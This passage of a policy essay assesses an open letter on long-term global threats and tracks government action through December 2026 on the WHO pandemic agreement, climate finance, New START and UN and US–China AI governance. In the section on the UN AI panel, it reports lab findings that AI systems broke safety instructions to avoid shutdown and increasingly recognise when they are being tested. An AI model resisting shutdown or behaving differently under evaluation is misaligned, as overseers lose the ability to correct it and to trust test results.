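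Hendrycks defended brevity by saying that longer statements can bury the main message and that people object to small details. He hoped the statement would lead others to think about policy. Being specific has not worked especially well either. The pause letter specified an action and how long it should last, but AI companies did not slow down and many sped up, as TechSpot pointed out in its coverage of the long-view letter. Altman complained that even the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

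A precise request has the advantage that everyone can see when it fails, as with the pause in AI training that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, which did not happen. It is much harder to tell whether leaders have "started to build" AI governance, so the long-view letter is easier to sign but also to ignore.

The best evidence of the letter's influence would be a minister who cited it, a government that changed its negotiating position after meeting The Elders, or an official's record of why it did. The Elders are willing to claim such effects, and in their review of 2024 they write that their call for sanctions on violent Israeli settlers "helped encourage unprecedented steps" by governments. For the letter, they report signatures, press coverage and the audience at an event. Their closest claim to a policy result is that their appearances around the Summit of the Future helped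 raise the profile of two UN texts, the Declaration on Future Generations and the non-binding Global Digital Compact, which covers AI. They probably had nothing stronger to report by April 2025.

### The nuclear model

The last objection concerns The Elders' 2023 proposal for an AI safety agency modelled partly on the IAEA, so it does not apply directly to the long-view letter.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) responded to similar ideas from Altman and the UN secretary-general. They argue mainly that nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas AI is mostly software. The materials are hard to make, so governments can control access to them, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces. People can copy AI software, use it for almost anything and, with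 open-source models, obtain it freely, so an inspector would have nothing comparable to look for.

Afina and Lewis also argued that the danger of nuclear weapons had been clear since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI when they wrote. They preferred other models, such as a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which could oversee the release of AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments. At the international level, they suggested a scientific panel like the one on climate change, or an agency like the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise its rules on radio.

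Supporters of inspections can reply that AI has a physical bottleneck too. Afina and Lewis acknowledge that training can take heavy investment and supercomputers. In the same newsletter that announced the long-view letter, the Future of Life Institute summarised a report on using computing power to govern AI. According to the report, computing power can be detected and counted, governments can deny people access to it, and only a few suppliers make the hardware. Uranium can be controlled for much the same reasons. The report also warns that governments could use such controls to infringe civil liberties or entrench authoritarian rule.

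That reply holds for the training of large new systems, but not for copies of a finished one. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, monitoring data centres cannot undo the release. A sensible arrangement might therefore combine inspections of the largest training projects with the staged release that Afina and Lewis recommend. The Global Call for AI Red Lines already proposes a similar mix of national and international checks.

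Trials could settle much of this. Governments would need to find out whether inspectors can use records of chip sales, electricity use or monitoring built into the hardware to detect a large training run that its owner is trying to hide. They would also need to know how soon developers with far less computing power can match the most advanced systems. If that takes only months, an agency like the IAEA would briefly delay the spread of dangerous capabilities but could not prevent it.

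## What governments have done since

The open letter claims that "when nations work together, these challenges can all be addressed". Only cases in which governments tried to agree can test that claim. On pandemics, they got as far as adopting a legally binding treaty.

### Pandemics

When the letter called for a pandemic treaty, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had been drafting one for two years and had three months left to finish it. They missed that deadline but kept negotiating. On 20 May 2025, fifteen months after the letter, their annual assembly adopted the text of the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as the first of its kind and legally binding.

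The agreement obliges its members to improve disease surveillance and prevention, strengthen their health systems, and cooperate on research, manufacturing and supply. Under its central bargain, countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices.

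Governments left the working rules for this exchange to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", which they have not yet agreed on. States cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it for it to take effect. The agreement was still not in force in December 2026.

Negotiators disagree over who has to give what, and when. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African countries want access and benefits on an equal footing. Under their proposal, samples and data would stay with the country or region that supplied them. Before using them, a manufacturer would have to accept that country's or region's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Some negotiators think companies could get the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan replied on behalf of its region that countries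 will share quickly only if they can trace what happens to their material and see what they get in return.

WHO members had still not agreed on basic terms in September 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network, describes a calm week of talks on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. The talks ended without consensus, and some delegations saw no reason to rush. In November, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged members to settle for a system that works and improve it later. They now aim to have the annex ready for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

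The annex talks are stuck because countries that supply pathogens and countries that make vaccines want different terms. The letter attributes inaction to leaders who lack will or ability, but that explains little of this delay, since heads of state endorsed the agreement at the UN in autumn 2026 and called for the annex talks to be concluded. A leader who looks decades ahead could still reject a bargain that seemed unfair.

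### Climate finance

In February 2024 governments were already due to set a new climate finance goal that November. At COP29, the UN climate conference in Baku, they agreed that richer countries would take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, up from the previous goal of $100 billion. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all sources, including private investors. Several developing countries immediately objected that the $300 billion goal was far too low. At COP30 in Belém a year later, governments called for efforts to triple funding by 2035 for adaptation, which means coping with floods, heat and other damage.

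COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, added little. The Turkish and Australian hosts proposed an overall political agreement, the "Antalya pact", that had no clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. Many developing countries complained that progress on finance was slow and that there was no decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

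Chatterjee and Kung (2026) put most of the blame on the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also from the Third World Network. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. The EU could equally say it was defending the long view. Both sides wanted climate action but disagreed about which part mattered most.

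The conference still produced some agreements. Its hosts counted 36 agreed agenda items, including climate finance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, though Chatterjee and Kung consider the results weak. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries backed a goal of getting 35% of the energy people use from electricity by 2035. Such a coalition can act without waiting for every government, although it cannot make the others pay.

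The best evidence for the letter's claim about cooperation is the 2015 Paris Agreement, even though it has fallen short. According to UNFCCC's *DRAFT TEXT* (2026), some projections made before the agreement put eventual warming above 4°C, whereas current national plans would limit it to about 2.6°C if governments carry them out in full. That would be a large improvement, achieved partly through slow and quarrelsome diplomacy, but warming would still be well above the 1.5°C limit that governments promised to pursue. In *The climate crisis will not wait for the world's geopolitics to improve*, written for The Elders a month before COP31, Brundtland (2026) said that climate finance "moves far slower than the pace of the climate crisis".

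### Nuclear weapons

Treaty limits on nuclear weapons are weaker than when the letter appeared. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's forces. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but the treaty was still legally in force in February 2024. It expired on 5 February 2026, and the two governments had not signed a replacement.

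New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021, so keeping legal limits on their long-range nuclear weapons would have required a new agreement. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. The arrangement would have been voluntary, with no inspections.

The signatories asked governments to relaunch talks, a less demanding step than agreeing on a treaty, which can take years. But the request was still open in July 2026, when the Nobel laureates issued their declaration at the Vatican.

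The United States and China have taken smaller steps. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments said they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Better communications could stop an accident from turning into a war, but they would not limit either country's weapons.

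### AI

Governments had the least to build on with AI. In February 2024 they had a voluntary declaration from a summit in Britain and a UN advisory body that was still at work. The letter asked them only to "start to build" global governance. They have met that modest request, but they have not created any worldwide body that can tell a government or company what to do.

#### The Global Digital Compact

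UN members adopted the Pact for the Future at the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. Neither text is binding. In the Compact, governments committed to creating an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it.

In a statement the following month, The Elders welcomed both proposals and urged governments to carry them out. They praised the AI safety summits for bringing the United States and China together, and also praised the plan for a network of national AI safety institutes. They wanted the UN to connect these efforts so that countries without advanced AI also had a say. They also asked for enforceable regulation, which the Compact does not contain, and repeated their 2023 warning about AI's rate of progress. The statement represents the views of only the twelve Elders who signed it, not of everyone who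 signed the open letter.

Governments negotiated for eleven more months to turn the commitment into working bodies. The General Assembly settled their terms without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel has 40 members. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, explains in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* that the panel's main task is to summarise existing research in one report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

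Military AI is outside the remit of both bodies. The United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (July 2025) limited them to "the non-military domain", and Telecom Live's *UN Resolution on AI Governance* reports the same limit in the adopted resolution. They therefore cannot take up AI in nuclear command systems, which combines two of the letter's four threats.

#### The panel's warning

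The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its two main reasons are that novices may be able to use AI for cyberattacks or dangerous biology, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

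In a United Nations (2026) press release, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, makes the stronger claim that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. A UN News timeline in Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* attributes his words to the whole panel. The difference matters because the report represents a broad consensus among members from countries that include the United States, China and Russia, while the quotation is one scientist's summary. The report also states that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government.

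The panel has not settled how large AI's risks are. The letter also left this open and gave no probability of a catastrophe. But governments now have a shared account of how a catastrophe could happen, from experts whom no single country chose. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may not have clear proof of a danger until it is too late to act. This is close to Tegmark's argument for safety engineering.

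The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled three to five times in the 22 months between the Compact and the first dialogue.

#### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. It lists areas of growing agreement, such as protecting children and helping poorer countries build their own expertise.

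Before the meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most others put safety first. In Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Tammsaar gave one explanation, that developing countries fear AI will leave them too far behind to catch up. For many of them, good AI governance means getting more AI. The letter's AI request covers both concerns but does not rank them.

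Every UN member can take part in the dialogue, and the panel gives them all the same evidence. Neither can write binding rules, inspect a data centre, make a company hand over information or punish anyone. The panel's chairs also chose not to recommend policies, because they thought doing so would politicise the science. The dialogue's future is uncertain. Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year remit.

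The United States sent working-level officials to Geneva, and its speaker stressed adoption and economic growth. Both leading AI powers have put effort into their own groups. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 countries joined the United States in a June statement on AI opportunities, and that 29 signed a July agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Domestic rules were not getting much stricter. A US order in June created a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to advanced models, and the EU postponed its AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months.

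#### Talks between the United States and China

At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The statements give November as the date of the next exchange but do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

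Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports that he insisted American labs must keep their lead. Days earlier, the US government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

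This understanding is broader than Biden and Xi's agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and it deals with military AI, which the UN bodies cannot discuss. But neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A person who approves a list of AI-selected targets in a few seconds is "involved", so the promise means little until the two sides define the word. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

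In September 2026, supporters of binding rules were still asking for negotiations to begin. The Elders called on the United States and China to start them, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that AI could become impossible to control without binding rules and independent oversight, according to Global Issues' *AI*. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights binds the states that ratify it, but it exempts national defence and was not meant to be a worldwide safety regime.

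### Did the letter make a difference?

Governments have done some of what the letter asked, but most of that work began before February 2024. WHO members started drafting the pandemic agreement in 2022. The plan to set a new climate finance goal dates from the 2015 Paris conference. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was already calling for AI rules in 2017 and set up his advisory body on AI in 2023.

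Many others made the same requests, often with more authority. In June 2026, for example, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) asked leaders to finish the pathogen annex. If a government changed its position, the effect of one appeal would be very hard to separate from the influence of the country's own diplomats, scientists, companies and voters.

The UN's public accounts of its AI work do not credit the letter. Johnson's timeline, which runs from Guterres's 2017 speech through the advisory body and the Compact to the Geneva dialogue, does not mention it, and neither does the press release for the panel's report. A minister may have cited it elsewhere, but The Elders claim only to have helped raise the Compact's profile.

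The most visible link to the letter is Bengio, who signed it and now co-chairs the panel. He was already an obvious candidate, as one of the world's best-known AI researchers and the chair of an international report on AI safety that governments had commissioned in 2023. The letter may be more likely to have influenced the pandemic agreement, because Brundtland lobbied Norway's foreign minister about it in Munich the same week the letter came out. Even there, The Elders' private diplomacy would deserve more credit than the open letter.

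### What governments adopted and what took effect

The table shows where the main agreements stood in early December 2026. A non-binding text never enters into force, but governments can still carry it out.

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Yes, May 2025 | No | No, because it needs the annex |
| Pathogen annex | No, due May 2027 | No | No |
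| COP29 finance goal | Yes, November 2024 | Not a separate treaty | Too early to judge; the target year is 2035 |
| Antalya pact | No | No | No |
| New START | Yes, 2010 | Expired February 2026 | Only in part after Russia's suspension in 2023 |
| Global Digital Compact, AI provisions | Yes, September 2024 | Non-binding | Yes: the panel has reported and the dialogue has met once |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Announced September 2026 | Non-binding | No public evidence yet of the channel in use |
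| US–China understanding on military AI | Announced by the US, November 2026 | Non-binding | Neither side has explained how it would work |
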